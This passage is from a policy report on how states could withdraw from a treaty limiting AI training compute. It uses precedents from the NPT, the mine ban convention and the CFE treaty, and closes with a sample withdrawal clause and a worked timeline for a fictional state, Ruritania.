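Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT. In *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole* (Goldschmidt, 2015), he points out that a state's comprehensive inspection agreement lapses automatically when the state leaves the treaty. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (Goldschmidt, 2020), he accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave, and looks for ways to dissuade them.

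Goldschmidt's main idea was that the Security Council should pass a binding resolution before the next case arose, so that the rules would not target any particular country. As Ford summarizes it, the resolution would:

- give the IAEA wider inspection powers in any state it found in breach
- keep a departing state's sensitive nuclear plants under inspection agreements that outlast its membership
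- forbid the state to use previously inspected material and plants for weapons
- define a withdrawal as a threat to international peace, which would open the way to binding measures

A narrower version of the last point would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in breach. The New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* adds that a violator would have to suspend uranium enrichment and similar work for a renewable period.

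Ford gives several reasons why the plan stalled. Iran wanted to keep its own exit easy. Russia and China, in Ford's view, tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned states think the NPT already favours the nuclear powers, and they oppose anything that makes leaving harder, even for violators. Ford also finds some merit in the complaint that it is unfair to change the exit terms after states have joined.

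The judgement on Russia and China needs some qualification, because both put their names to the 2015 NPT Review Conference paper, which recommended that a departing state's nuclear material stay under inspection and that suppliers be able to demand it back. But the paper was not binding, and the Security Council has only "encouraged" suppliers to recover such items.

An AI treaty can avoid the fairness problem by including these terms from the start. Exporters could also sell chips on the condition that the buyer returns them if it leaves the treaty, as Ford recommends for nuclear supplies. This would constrain most countries, but not one that makes its own chips.

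### One length or several

A treaty could set a longer notice period for states with more computing capacity, although a uniform period is simpler. If the other parties need nine months to respond and the treaty bans preparation, the formula for the minimum length gives 7.5 months for a state with working data centres and 3.5 months for one that must build them.

This would reverse the usual complaint about the NPT, because the strongest members would be bound for longest. The United States and China would probably both fall into the top band, so neither would gain an advantage over the other. Capacity would be hard to measure, though. A state near the threshold could sell chips shortly before giving notice, or keep them in a neighbouring country. Basing the notice period on the most chips the state had controlled at any time in the previous two years, at home or abroad, would prevent these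 simpler evasions but would not account for hidden stocks.

States could also adjust the period at regular reviews as restarts become faster. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years and suggest that even this may be too slow. Their draft requires the Executive Council to approve amendments unanimously, so either the United States or China could block a longer period. A state might also rush to leave before a review likely to lengthen the wait. Setting the period equal to the response time avoids much of this trouble, because the period then doesn't depend on restart time.

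Some treaties, including the nuclear ban treaty, extend the wait during war. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a six-month notice period, but a state that is at war when the period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could leave that treaty because they were at peace. Ukraine could not, even though Russia, which never joined, was using mines against it.

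Ukraine therefore tried to suspend the treaty. Its one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (2025), reached the UN on 18 July 2025 and gave 17 July as the suspension's starting date. Several parties objected, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that a meeting of the parties in December concluded that "the Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation".

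In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), law professor Robert Kolb agrees that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty with immediate effect. He also suggests that strict exit rules might discourage states from joining such treaties, for fear of fighting at a disadvantage. That fear would be greater under a compute limit. A great power that is often at war could be unable to leave for years because of a conflict unrelated to AI. An AI treaty is probably better without this wartime extension.

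### An emergency route

Ukraine's case also shows that a state in serious danger may invent an emergency exit if the treaty lacks one. General treaty law offers little support for such an exit. Ukraine appears to have relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, but the Lieber Institute article notes that no international tribunal has accepted that argument since the Vienna Convention entered into force.

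A shorter notice period would be useful when another party has broken the limit, or when an outsider will pass it so soon that no ordinary notice period would suit everyone. But if each state could declare its own emergency, the shorter period would soon become the normal one. A state invoking the supreme-interests clause already claims that extraordinary events have put it in danger, so it would be unlikely to choose the longer wait.

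Two restrictions would keep the exception narrow. First, inspectors would have to confirm physical facts, such as a banned training run or a nearly finished data centre with enough chips for one. Second, the parties could then vote to raise or remove the limit, but only for all of them on the same day. This would give a state with a genuine fear the freedom it needed without helping one that only wanted to get ahead.

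The accused state should have no vote. But the draft by Scher and colleagues has a two-member Executive Council, so excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone. A vote of all the parties avoids this, though it gives states without advanced AI a say in whether the leading powers may resume development. Because the vote might fail or come too late, a threatened party should give ordinary notice at once and seek emergency relief while the notice runs.

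### What the other parties may do

The remaining parties could keep the treaty in full, suspend it as soon as they receive the notice, or stop being bound by it when the departing state does.

States will sometimes tolerate an imbalance for years, as they did under the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Russia announced in July 2007 that it would stop implementing the treaty after 150 days, according to NTI, but it did not complete its withdrawal until 2023. The NATO members waited until then to declare that keeping the treaty while Russia did not was "unsustainable" and that they intended to suspend it, in a statement republished by SeaWaves. They could wait because tanks and artillery change the military balance slowly, whereas a rival's training run could change it in months.

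According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Belarus suspended that treaty in October 2023 toward particular members only, citing the Vienna Convention's article on serious breaches. A state can suspend inspections or exchanges of information this way, but not a compute limit, because a state that trains a model above the limit exceeds it with respect to every member.

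If the other parties' obligations were suspended as soon as one state gave notice, a race would start that day. The others could begin training while the departing state was still bound, which would give it a strong reason to stop complying too. After the mutual suspension of the INF Treaty, the remaining months of notice protected nobody. If the others instead stayed fully bound, each would have to give its own notice and wait while the first state moved ahead.

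A common release date is the best compromise. The other parties stay below the limit during the notice period, then are released from it on the same day as the departing state. If the standstill applies only to the departing state, the others can keep buying chips and building monitored data centres within the ordinary rules, so the departing state gets no head start. The release should apply only if the departing state could exceed the limit fairly soon. Otherwise the exit of a country with no AI industry would release the United States and China from the limit.

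A common release date could still set off a race when it arrives, and governments might start preparing months earlier. Scher and colleagues fear that others would follow the first state to leave. The release would make leaving first less rewarding, but it could also cause the whole limit to collapse after one withdrawal. The other parties could still keep the limit among themselves, and some of them should do so if Gan's model is right that restarting can be more dangerous than waiting.

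### A sample clause

The clause below, written for this report, combines these choices. The nine-month period in paragraph 3 is a placeholder taken from the middle estimate of response time.

| Text | Note |
|---|---|
| 1. A Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. | States already accept this ground, although it restrains them very little. |
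| 2. It shall send the Secretariat a written notice that describes those events and lists its AI chips, computing clusters and stored models. | The list gives inspectors a starting point. Hidden chips are its main weakness. |
| 3. Within three days, the Secretariat shall forward the notice to all Parties or return it for missing items. Withdrawal takes effect [nine] months after the notice goes to all Parties. | The Secretariat checks that the notice is complete, without judging the reasons. Every party has the same start date. |
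| 4. The Party may revoke its notice before withdrawal takes effect. Time under a revoked notice does not count towards a later one. | A government can change its mind, but it cannot save up an almost finished notice. |
| 5. Until then the Party remains bound. It shall not acquire or move AI chips, enlarge a cluster, install faster links between chips or start a training run that needs approval. The notice period stops while inspectors report a breach of this paragraph. | The standstill covers visible preparation. Hiring and coding remain lawful because a ban would be too hard to check. |
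| 6. Inspectors shall verify the list within 30 days and have continuous access to the listed sites. The Party may not vote on or veto inspections in its territory. | This prevents a repeat of 1993. A state that refuses access commits an ordinary breach of the treaty. |
| 7. The Parties shall meet within 21 days of the start of the notice period, and again at least 60 days before it ends. | The first meeting is for bargaining and the second for deciding on a response. |
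| 8. If inspectors find that the withdrawing Party could exceed the limit within a year of leaving, the limit ceases to bind the other Parties on the day it leaves. | Nobody has to serve a second notice period. A minor state's exit leaves the limit in place. |
| 9. If inspectors confirm that another State has exceeded the limit or is about to, the Parties may, by a two-thirds vote, raise or lift the limit for all of them. The State concerned has no vote. | This is the only emergency route. No party can use it alone. |

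Suppose Ruritania, which has its chips in storage and could restart in 3.5 months, gives notice under this clause.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| March | The Secretariat forwards the notice on 1 March, so the exit is due on 1 December. The parties meet by 22 March, and inspectors finish checking the list by the 31st. |
| April | Inspectors confirm that Ruritania could pass the limit within a year of leaving. The other parties now know that they will be free on the same day. |
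| May | Negotiations begin over Ruritania's reasons for leaving. |
| June | Ruritania moves chips out of a warehouse. Inspectors report the breach on 11 June, and the clock stops. |
| July | The chips are back by 1 July, and the clock restarts. The exit is now due on 21 December. The other parties agree on sanctions. |
| August | Governments begin putting the sanctions into national law. |
| September | An offer to raise the limit slightly for everyone fails. |
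| October | The parties hold their second meeting by the 22nd. |
| November | The other parties complete their response at the end of the month, nine months after the notice. |
| December | Ruritania can still revoke its notice until the 20th. It leaves on the 21st, and the limit no longer binds anyone. |
| February | A rival with working data centres could have a model above the limit early in the month. |
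| April | Ruritania could have its own model early in the month, about 13 months after its notice. |

Without the standstill, Ruritania could have set up its clusters before leaving on 1 December and had its model by mid-January. The other parties would still have had more than the nine months they needed.

If Ruritania ignored the clause and started work on 1 March, its model could be ready by mid-June. Inspectors with access to the warehouses would probably notice within days that the chips were leaving. The other parties would then have about three months, which is enough time for only the quickest response. Paragraph 9 would let them vote to lift the limit before Ruritania finished.
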